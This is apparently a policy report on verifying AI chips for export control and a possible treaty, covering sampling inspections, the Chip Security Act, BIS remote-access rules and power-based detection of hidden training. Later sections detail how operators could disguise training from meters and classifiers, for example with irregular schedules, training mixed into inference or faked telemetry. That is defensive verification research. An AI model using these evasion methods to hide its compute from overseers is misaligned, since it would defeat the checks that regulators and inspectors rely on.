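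On-site inspections are the most expensive check, and nobody has time to examine 100,000 chips one by one. Fortunately, inspectors don't need to. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. If an inspector picks one entry from the list at random, there is a 99% chance that the chip is there. The chance that 300 random picks are all there is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. The same 300 checks would work almost equally well on a list of a million chips with 1% missing, because the share that is missing matters far more than the length of the list. Small thefts are much harder to catch:

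| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 100 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | about 26,000 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector picks which chips to check, and that the operator can't fill the gaps before the inspector arrives. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers that together weigh about 16 tonnes. With a week's notice, the operator could borrow that many from another site, deliver them in a lorry or two, and return them afterwards. The inspector's chance of finding a gap would then fall from 95% to zero, however carefully they drew the sample.

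Inspections have to be unannounced, or at such short notice that nobody can move the hardware. If a company has several sites, inspectors should visit them at the same time or stop transfers between them during the inspection. They should also check each chip's cryptographic identity, since an operator can stick a new serial number on an old server.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, a bill that lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. A marked-up draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists four options:

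- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls all the chips and can account for them;
- ping-based location checks;
- any other mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce finds can establish location with significant confidence.

In June 2026, Huizenga offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the House defence bill. The amendment would let Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company, so one exporter might have to use landmark servers while another signed certificates. It would not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to chips.

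Most of Huizenga's deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If that were 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report by late July 2027 and propose regulations by late September. The final rule and the requirement would follow by the end of 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to decide whether to require them.

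In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects that this is far too slow. The first version of the bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the basic requirement. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, a serious weakness because operators could easily move servers. Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

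Chip companies have disputed whether the checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

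Nvidia's announcement later that month mostly settles the question in Foster's favour, at least for its newer chips, because Nvidia can't easily argue that location checks are infeasible while making customers use them. The word "untested" is easier to defend, because nobody has yet run such a system against smugglers trying hard to beat it.

The cost to the government looks modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million over 2026 to 2031. That figure excludes what companies would spend on servers and software.

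The Chip Security Act was still a bill in early December 2026. Its supporters hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of chip bills that committee members want in the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, citing Politico).

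Two parts of the bill are directly relevant to a treaty. Huizenga's version would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and to make companies supply the information. Rehman wants this to be mandatory because the records could later help verify a treaty. The records would help, and they would be hard to reconstruct years later, once resellers had closed and their paperwork had disappeared.

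The marked-up draft of July 2025 shows that the bill would once have required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", which are ways to check what a chip is computing. Huizenga's version omits them. That study would have been more useful to a treaty inspector than anything else in the bill.

### Chips at home and chips made in China

Avellar suggests that export controls offer a chance to test tools that could later support international agreements on AI. Avellar is right about the tools, because a landmark server in Virginia can time a chip's reply as well as one in Singapore, and the sampling calculation works for any list of chips. But export controls begin with a chip that someone has sold abroad and recorded.

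Many of the chips under a treaty would be in the United States. Huizenga's version exempts chips there from its requirements, which makes sense in a law against smuggling but would leave out most of the American developers whose training a treaty would limit. The gap is mainly legal, because Nvidia and its distributors also have sales records for American customers, and Congress could require them to report those sales.

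Cryptographic keys are also harder to trust under a treaty than under export control. BIS can trust Nvidia's keys because Nvidia has little reason to help a smuggler fake a location. Under a treaty, Chinese verifiers would be checking American data centres using signatures from American chips. If Nvidia had kept copies of the keys, or the US government had obtained them, a computer in Virginia could answer location checks in place of chips running at a secret site in Nevada. CSET's proposal for a third party certified by BIS wouldn't help. Verifiers would need to generate the keys themselves or inspect how Nvidia generates them, and until then they would have to rely more on visits.

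Treaties and export controls also need different levels of accuracy. IAPS separates showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country from the harder problem of finding out where it is. The first is often enough for export controllers, but treaty inspectors need the second, because a training run in an unknown building in a permitted country could still break the agreement. IAPS suggests that finding where chips are could reveal large clusters in a region and give a rough idea of the size of model they could train. But this works only if the chips reply, and a state hiding a cluster would disconnect it.

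Chips that China designs and makes for itself, such as Huawei's, pose a larger problem. Nvidia's software does not run on them, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't cover them. A treaty would need Chinese manufacturers to add similar signing features, and it would need a trustworthy count of the chips they had made. Chips sold before the treaty might never have the features, so inspectors would have to find them and count them by hand.

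### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Checking a sample of declared chips can reveal that a listed chip is missing, but even perfect checks can't reveal a chip that was never listed. Inspectors can partly address this by also picking racks at random on the data centre floor and looking up each chip in the registry. This can find undeclared chips in declared buildings, but not undeclared buildings.

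In a report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain. Few factories can make advanced chips, so verifiers could count chips as they leave the factories, follow them to data centres, and look for any that go missing on the way. States could use satellites and other intelligence to search for chips that this tracking misses. They concede that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place.

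The accounting has to be very good. Suppose factories have produced five million AI chips and verifiers can account for 98% of them. That would be impressive, since chips are sold through resellers and broken ones are thrown away. But the remaining 2% is 100,000 chips, as many as the approved company used. Verifiers would have to show that most of the missing chips were scattered, broken or idle.

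Smuggling makes this problem much worse for a treaty. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 chips into China. Those chips left the factories legally and then disappeared from the records, so verifiers could know that they existed without knowing where to look. Every shipment that BIS prevents or traces now leaves fewer missing chips for treaty inspectors to find later, which may be export enforcement's most valuable contribution to a treaty.

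Large clusters are easier to find by searching for buildings. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts once the rest of its server and the cooling are included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. That takes large electrical substations and a lot of cooling equipment, both of which show up in satellite images. A cluster of 10,000 needs only about 14 megawatts, which plenty of ordinary factories and data centres use. A cheat willing to train more slowly could therefore use a smaller cluster that is harder to spot.

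Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so a cheat would have to get past several at once. One consists of security features inside the chips, and two use monitoring devices attached to them. All three work only if the verifier already knows where the chips are. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes, and could reveal a hidden site.

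People are a promising source because a secret data centre needs a lot of them. Suppose 500 engineers, electricians and guards know about one, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

If careful vetting and the threat of prison cut each person's chance to 0.05%, the total falls to about 22%. The state hiding the site can strongly influence these odds, and it can also reduce the number of people who understand what the building is for. Whistleblowers would therefore be a much better safeguard in countries where reporting a violation is safe, and a treaty would have to rely more heavily on chip accounting and intelligence elsewhere.

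## Establishing who is using the chips

A perfect location check could show that a chip is in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, but not whose work it is doing. A Malaysian cloud company may own the chip and have rented it that morning to an engineer in Shanghai. The chip would respond to the landmark server in the same way whoever was renting it.

### Renting chips in another country

Chinese developers have used this route for some time. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and others were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres, where they rented computing power from foreign operators, according to an article in the Korean outlet iNews24 (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*).

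A customer renting chips opens an account, sends its code and data over the network, runs the job on the provider's machines and downloads the result, so no chip crosses a border. A finished model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than five hours to download over an ordinary one-gigabit connection.

For years BIS did not treat remote use of chips as an export. It concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Shanghai company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore lawfully use one in Thailand through the cloud.

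The practice attracted much more attention in July 2026, when a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, brought out a model called Kimi K3 whose benchmark scores came close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of also using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. It also reports that a few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began to compile two lists, one of countries whose black markets move chips into China and one of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. Remote use was legal, so the second list was unusual work for enforcement staff.

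It was also unclear whether BIS could restrict cloud rentals, since Congress had designed the agency's powers around the movement of goods. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to settle the question, but the Senate had not passed it by August. BIS went ahead with restrictions in November without the new law.

### Checking the customer

Suppose a cloud company in Johor wants to buy 2,000 H100s. The exporter can look into the company's owners, its ultimate parent, its links to companies BIS has listed, and whether its plans fit its business.

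To find the owners, the exporter searches company filings and follows the shareholders from one company to the next. Avellar recommends specialised software for this, because smugglers often hide behind several layers of companies. The search can only find what somebody has filed, so it may miss a smuggler whose friend holds the shares for them. The result also goes out of date if the owners sell the company after the chips arrive.

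The ultimate parent matters because BIS has required a licence for Chinese-owned buyers, wherever they operate, since November 2023. If the Johor company belonged to a group based in Hangzhou, its chips would need a licence. If it had Malaysian owners and rented every chip to that group, checking its ultimate parent would reveal no problem.

A start-up founded in Beijing could also move its headquarters to Singapore and leave most of its engineers where they were. Discovering after delivery that a company has a Chinese parent may have little effect. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS told genuine data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules that they did not have to stop using the chips they already held.

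The exporter should also check the company, its directors and its addresses against the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. This is good at catching known offenders, but a shell company registered last month has no record to match. BIS published a set of red flags in May 2025 to help with such cases, which Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion* summarises. They include disguised end users and the misuse of data centres.

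Finally, the exporter can compare the declared use with what it knows about the customer's business. A furniture importer that suddenly wants 2,000 H100s would need to explain why. This check is weakest for cloud companies, because renting out computing power is their business. The Johor company can declare its use truthfully without naming any of the people who will use the chips.

Avellar concedes that customer checks of this kind work before a sale but cannot serve as continuing monitoring. An AI chip may run for five years after the sale, and in those years the cloud provider knows far more than the exporter, including who pays, which accounts are active, and how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Avellar suggests that if BIS began to regulate cloud access, providers could compare each customer's declared use with its known business.

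The provider also earns money from the customers it is supposed to scrutinize, and some providers may be involved in diversion themselves. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major Nvidia customer, of passing Nvidia chips to China. An exporter that relies on intermediaries to report on their own customers has no good way to tell which intermediaries are honest.

### The 2025 statement on training

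BIS first addressed the use of rented chips for training before it had a general rule on renting. In its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued on 13 May that year, the bureau warned that three activities might need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau;
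- changing the use of chips that a provider already holds, so that they train models for such parties;
- helping with such training as a "U.S. person", which could include an American engineer who works at a data centre in Johor.

The statement defines training as feeding large quantities of data into a model while algorithms evaluate its output and improve its performance. The definition has no compute threshold, so it covers small models as well as very large ones.

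The licence requirement depends on whom the training is for. It applies when the supplier or provider knows that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, and BIS reminded companies that they may not "self-blind" to avoid finding out. A provider that learned its Shanghai customer worked for Chinese military intelligence would therefore need a licence before training a model for it. The provider would not need one under this rule to train a larger and more dangerous model on the same number of chips for a Toronto company with no such ties.

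A Shanghai company training an ordinary commercial chatbot would probably not need a licence under the statement either. Its provider would still have reason to worry, because BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that *could* support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule.

BIS had also written more detailed conditions for data centres that it approved in advance as "validated end users", and these did distinguish between kinds of work. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, still carried them in August 2026. They let a data centre fine-tune a model in category 4E091 (train it further after its main training) if this took no more than 25% of the operations in the original training, and they did not prohibit inference. To apply them, an operator would have had to know what its customers' jobs were and count the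 operations in them, which is close to a treaty inspector's work. But the conditions relied on category 4E091, which BIS deleted in November.

### The control on data centres

The same November rule created a new control on remote access, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives certain customers computing power with an aggregate TPP above 12,000,000. These customers are companies from China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, including their foreign subsidiaries. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close allies, and officials judge each licence application case by case.

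Suppose a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s. If it plans to rent 500 of them, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 million, to a company from Shanghai, § 744.24 does not apply. If it plans to rent the company 800, with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, its supplier needs a licence.

Splitting the 800 chips between Tokyo and Osaka doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold, which also applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one unit. The firm advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would count them together, and whether to keep their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. But a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at every one. It would have trouble training one large model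 that way, but it could easily run ten smaller experiments or generate training text for a model in China.

It is also unclear which customers a data centre has to count together. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be over the threshold if counted together but far below it if counted separately. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider submitting public comments on the threshold and the method of adding up.

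The control also covers later changes of use. If the Japanese data centre bought its chips for local customers and took on the Shanghai company a year later, it would need a licence then, even though the chips had not moved and the original exporter had done nothing wrong. BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips within Japan. The new control avoids a direct clash with the bureau's 2009 opinion because BIS attaches the condition to the chips and does not call the rental itself an export. The licence requirement still applies if the server also contains foreign chips, since owners can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts.

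Some data centres were already renting this much to Chinese companies when the rule came out. They have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable, so BIS may have to defend them in court.

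The licence applications should at least give BIS a useful list of large data centres with Chinese customers. Operators must also examine who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Providers who want to comply with the rule must therefore keep checking their customers, which fills part of the gap Avellar identified.

The control still has two gaps. BIS wrote it for data centres abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

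The exemption makes sense, but somebody has to check that the chips are running recommender systems. Alibaba runs online shops, ByteDance runs social media, and both train large AI models. Either could rent 5,000 H100s for recommendations and switch them to training a language model over a weekend. To notice the change, the provider would have to monitor what the chips were doing as well as who was paying for them.

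### How much computing the threshold allows

Since TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the threshold at 16 bits is

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so some 760 of them reach the threshold. Faster chips reach it with fewer. At 40% of full speed for 90 days, a cluster of this size would do

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

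It would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would take it about 13 months. The table compares it with larger clusters, including the one on which DeepSeek trained V3. (An H800 has the same TPP as an H100.)

| Chips | Size relative to the § 744.24 threshold | FLOP in 90 days at 40% of full speed | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 760 H100s | 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | more than 10 years |
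| 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek) | 2.7 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | nearly 4 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 13 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | more than 9 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 130 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 29 days |

BIS set the threshold far below the cluster size a company would want for a large frontier run. That is reasonable because the bureau wants to keep Chinese companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and 760 H100s can do a lot of useful inference. DeepSeek's cluster would also have been well over the limit, so the control would cover a developer that trains good models on relatively few chips.

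But the threshold measures only how fast the chips could work. The operator does not have to find out whether the customer uses them for training, and the length of the rental doesn't seem to matter. Read literally, the control applies to 800 H100s that a Chinese company rents for one afternoon but not to 700 that it rents for ten years. At the same utilisation, the smaller cluster would do about 19,000 times as much computing.

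### What customer records could do for a treaty

Providers' rental records would be very useful to a treaty inspector if they showed how many chips each customer rented and for how many hours. An H100 at full speed does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a customer would need at least about 1.2 million chip-days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or roughly 3,200 H100s running for a year. Most customers are far below that figure, and the inspector could set them aside without knowing anything about their work.

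Records that stopped at BIS's threshold would be enough for that purpose, but not for a treaty with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 320 H100s could reach in a year at full speed. This matters because drafters might have to lower the cap as algorithms improve.

Inspectors would also need to add up one customer's rentals across many providers. Suppose a company rents 20,000 H100s from each of five providers for 100 days. At 40% of full speed, each provider supplies about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below a cap of 10²⁶, but the total is 3.5 × 10²⁶. Linking the sites into one training run would be difficult, though some developers might manage it. BIS's idea of counting linked data centres together is therefore a good starting point for a treaty, if inspectors can apply it to competing providers that would rather not share their records.

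The customer might also rent through five different subsidiaries. Ownership checks would carry over best here, because tracing a Malaysian shell company to its parent in Hangzhou takes the same kind of search as finding that five companies in five countries belong to one AI developer. BIS and exporters are already building the databases and experience for these searches, and treaty inspectors could use both with little change.

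However, they could not use BIS's selection of customers. Exporters check whether a buyer has owners in China or other D:5 countries, and once satisfied that it has none, they have little reason to look further. The approved company with its 100,000 H100s would pass every check described here, as would an American developer renting from an American cloud provider. A Chinese developer using Huawei chips in Shanghai would not be checked at all.

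The approved company also owns its chips, so it pays no rental bills that an inspector could read. A treaty would have to require companies to keep the same records for their own research teams as they keep for paying customers. The internal records would be easier to falsify than customer records, since no second company would hold a copy. An inspector could compare them with electricity use, but that would only help to show whether the chips were busy.

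Honest and complete records could show that one company had used 100,000 H100s for 100 days, but even they would not show the most important thing, which is whether the company had been training a model or answering requests from chatbot users.

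## Detecting training that was not declared

Export controllers have no procedure for telling whether a data centre is training a model or running one. A treaty inspector would need one even at a site where the location, the owner and the number of chips all matched the paperwork. An approved company might declare its 100,000 H100s and say they answer chatbot requests. Reading the code on the chips would show whether this was true, but it would also expose the company's secrets. In 2026, several researchers tested a less intrusive method, which is to measure the chips' electricity use.

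### The rhythm of a training run

A developer trains a large model on thousands of chips, giving them different pieces of text. In each training step, a chip runs its text through the model, calculates how the parameters should change to improve the model's output, and exchanges its results with the other chips so that they all apply the same update. Every chip must wait for the slowest one before starting the next step.

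During training, chips use more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. Because they work in step, the whole cluster's power use falls and rises about once a second. Published measurements suggest that calculation fills 55–80% of each step and that power drops by about 30% for the rest. On 100,000 H100s, the load would drop by roughly 20 megawatts and recover every second. Data centre and grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

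Power use also goes up and down during inference, but not at a steady frequency as it does in training. Requests arrive at random, and the serving software adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones at every step.

### A meter on the power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this beat in simulated readings from a power meter that belongs to the verifier. The meter would sit on the supply to the site or to a rack of servers, where the operator could not change its readings with software. In some simulations, a large training run used 90% of the chips' power, and in the others inference replaced it. All the simulations included a background of small training jobs.

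Real training runs don't keep perfect time, because chips overheat and networks get congested. A standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a perfectly steady beat, but only 59% once the beat drifted slightly and 23% when it drifted more. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
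2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies, and subtract points whenever it jumps from one frequency to another.
4. Flag the recording if its path scores higher than 99% of recordings from sites without a large training run.

This caught at least 96% of the training runs, and nearly all of them when the drift was moderate. The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

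They then tested eight ways of hiding from the detector, most at several strengths, assuming an operator who knew exactly how it worked. In 43 of the 46 combinations, the detector caught at least 95% of runs. It caught every run when training made up only a fifth of the load. Only a very irregular training schedule hid a large share of the recordings, up to 73%.

A frontier run lasts for weeks or months, though, so a verifier has far more than one recording. The verifier has to combine them carefully, because a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, applied to each recording, would flag an honest site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues used a running score that should raise a false alarm at no more than about one honest site in a thousand. Over a day, it caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise.

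The disguise also increased the compute needed for training. A small language model trained on the irregular schedule needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality as one trained on a regular schedule. At that rate, the approved company's 100-day run would take 193 days, all of them metered. Another version of the disguise hid 55% of recordings but needed 267% more compute, and the verifier caught every run that used it within six hours.

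These numbers may not hold in practice. Nearly all of the runs that escaped detection for a day would have escaped it indefinitely, because their scores did not build up over time. The simulation also gave each run a random beat, so an operator who chose one deliberately might escape more than 13% of the time. The cost estimate comes from a model with 30 million parameters, tens of thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Published measurements support the simulated training, but nobody has compared the simulated inference with readings from a real data centre.

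### Sensors on individual chips

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested detection on real hardware, but with at most eight chips working together. It used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, collected once a second. These readings contain none of the model's data or parameters. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip and built a classifier to separate training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and mistook about 3% of other work for training.

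They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had seen before. It also caught at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once, even under unfamiliar disguises, because data passing between chips leaves further clues. It did worst against an evader who had studied its inner workings, catching 43–87% of these cases when it had not seen the particular disguise. The previous version had missed up to 94%. This weakness against new disguises favours a state, which could perfect one in private and use it once.

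The bigger weakness is that software on the approved company's own machines collects the readings, so the company could replace them with fake ones. Against a company willing to do this, Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip protects the readings, signs them, and refuses to run an altered version of the monitoring software.

Cloud providers are in a better position because they control the machines their customers rent. A provider could use this method now to check whether a customer that claimed to be running a model was training one. The method would help less with BIS's exemption for recommender systems. These systems need training too, so evidence of training wouldn't show whether ByteDance was improving its video recommendations or building a language model.

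Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, so their measurements did not depend on the operator's software. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

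A single chip doesn't wait for others, so the regular pattern in power use that makes a large cluster easy to spot nearly disappears. The best clue was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, which happens because the speed of its memory limits that step.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the other three detected the training at least 99% of the time. A classifier trained the same way detected the fourth, which mixed small updates into a lot of inference, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power raised detection to at least 98%. But they wrote that rule after studying the disguise, and a verifier may not have that advantage.

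### Comparing a chip with its own record

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had warned in 2024 that operators could probably fool such classifiers with little loss, for example by slowing training by 20% to make it look like inference. Scher and Thiergart suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they could confirm a chip was running an approved model and record its power use as it ran. After leaving, the inspectors would check only whether the chip's power use departed from that recording.

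Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The check learned only from approved activities (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle), yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 bursts of training concealed within approved inference, some only five seconds long, with a typical delay of three seconds.

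This avoids the difficulty of moving a classifier from one setting to another. Kimpson tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The classifier trained to resist disguises labelled all the prompt-reading as training, and the one trained without disguises completely missed one of the hidden runs.

However, the check depends on an uncontaminated original recording. When training made up about 5% of the data that set the alarm level, the check missed all of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with that would have thought it worked. Inspectors would have to control what the chips ran during the recording. They would also have to repeat the recording over several days, because when the reference came from a few minutes of one session, the check wrongly flagged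 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm shows only that the chip has done something undeclared. The check also flagged almost all non-AI work, so it could not distinguish a secret training run from a weather forecast. Kimpson compares the alarms to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a violation.

### Honest data centres that look suspicious

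Kimpson's check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work on one chip. On 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour. The chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the alarm rate for busy chips is very uncertain.

The verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run involves thousands of chips at once. But legitimate changes can also affect thousands of chips. If the company introduced a new chatbot overnight, every chip running it could stop matching its recording in the same way. The company would have to declare the new model in advance and let inspectors record it.

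Across a whole site, some inference pulses like training. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk jobs that process large batches of text and groups of servers that only read prompts. A chip's power management can also produce a slow pulse. They suggest that verifiers keep a list of harmless pulse frequencies for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. An operator who knew the list could try to train at one of those frequencies.

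Data centres may install batteries to smooth out the swings in power demand that worry grid operators, and a large enough battery would also flatten the regular rise and fall in power use that a training run produces. A meter between the battery and the chips would solve this, as long as inspectors knew the battery was there.

Treaties may also allow some training. If the approved company may fine-tune small models, its power supply can show a beat from legal training, and the inspector can't tell from the beat how large the run is.

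### When training is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of it is inference. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Suppose the developer generates attempts on 90,000 chips and updates the model on another 10,000. Sensors on the 90,000 chips would correctly indicate inference, even though those chips were also contributing to the new model.

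None of these experiments was designed to test reinforcement learning at scale, but the closest evidence is discouraging. In both classifier studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed a little training into a lot of inference, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does even when no one is trying to hide it.

Drafters could respond by counting all the compute that contributes to a model, including the attempts. The inspector would then have to find out whether the text a chip generated went to a customer or into a training set, which electricity measurements cannot show.

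### How much work a meter can miss

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that comparing a site's total energy use with the work it declares puts only a weak limit on hidden training, because the energy used per operation varies so much. Measurements on an A100 ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending on the numbers being multiplied.

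If the declared work is cheaper than the verifier has to allow for, the operator can spend the difference on something else. The largest amount of hidden work that would still look normal is

hidden operations = (range in cost per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest cost per hidden operation

The overhead is the energy that a chip uses for anything other than calculation. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so a chip fully occupied with declared work has no room for it. The worst case is a chip that spends 42% of its capacity on declared work. As a share of what the chip could do at full speed, the hidden work could then reach

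0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

where 0.26 comes from the overhead. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work in an 8-bit format runs twice as fast. This calculation gives the operator every possible advantage at once, and a real one would probably do worse. In a test on an actual A100, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above that of an honest run.

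Extra information narrows the range. The table applies the A100 results to the approved company, whose chips could do 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at full speed. H100s would give somewhat different figures.

| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity | Hidden operations on 100,000 chips in 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
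| Also that any hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as training usually does | 0.66 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.23 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The energy cost of the declared work, plus favourable assumptions about hidden work and overhead | 0.059 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |

The company's secret run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used about 0.4 of its capacity. Only the last row would rule out a run above the example cap of 10²⁶. That result requires the verifier to know the chips' clock speed, which no available method can establish, and to assume that hidden work used at least as much energy per operation as two language-model jobs that the researchers measured. For now, power readings seem better for identifying the kind of work chips do than for measuring the amount.

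### Getting sensors into the building

Export control already supplies some of the information these methods need. The verifier can use a reliable list of sites to decide where to put meters, and sales records show how many chips each site should have. If a site uses more power than its declared chips seem to explain, the inspector can ask why.

Physical access would also carry over, but inspectors would need more of it. They would have to install the sensors, look for batteries and extra power supplies, and control what the chips ran while recording approved work. They could not do any of this through a video tour. An inspector can check a sample of serial numbers in a day, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes would probably need continuous monitoring on site.

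Tamper-evident seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, could help to show that chips are still inside a server and could protect a meter's readings. Signed messages from chips are also useful for both purposes. Nvidia's location tool already uses them, and a system based on the chips' own readings would need to send those readings in a similar way. But a signature doesn't help if the operator can alter a reading before the chip signs it, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham write that chips with the necessary protection do not yet exist.

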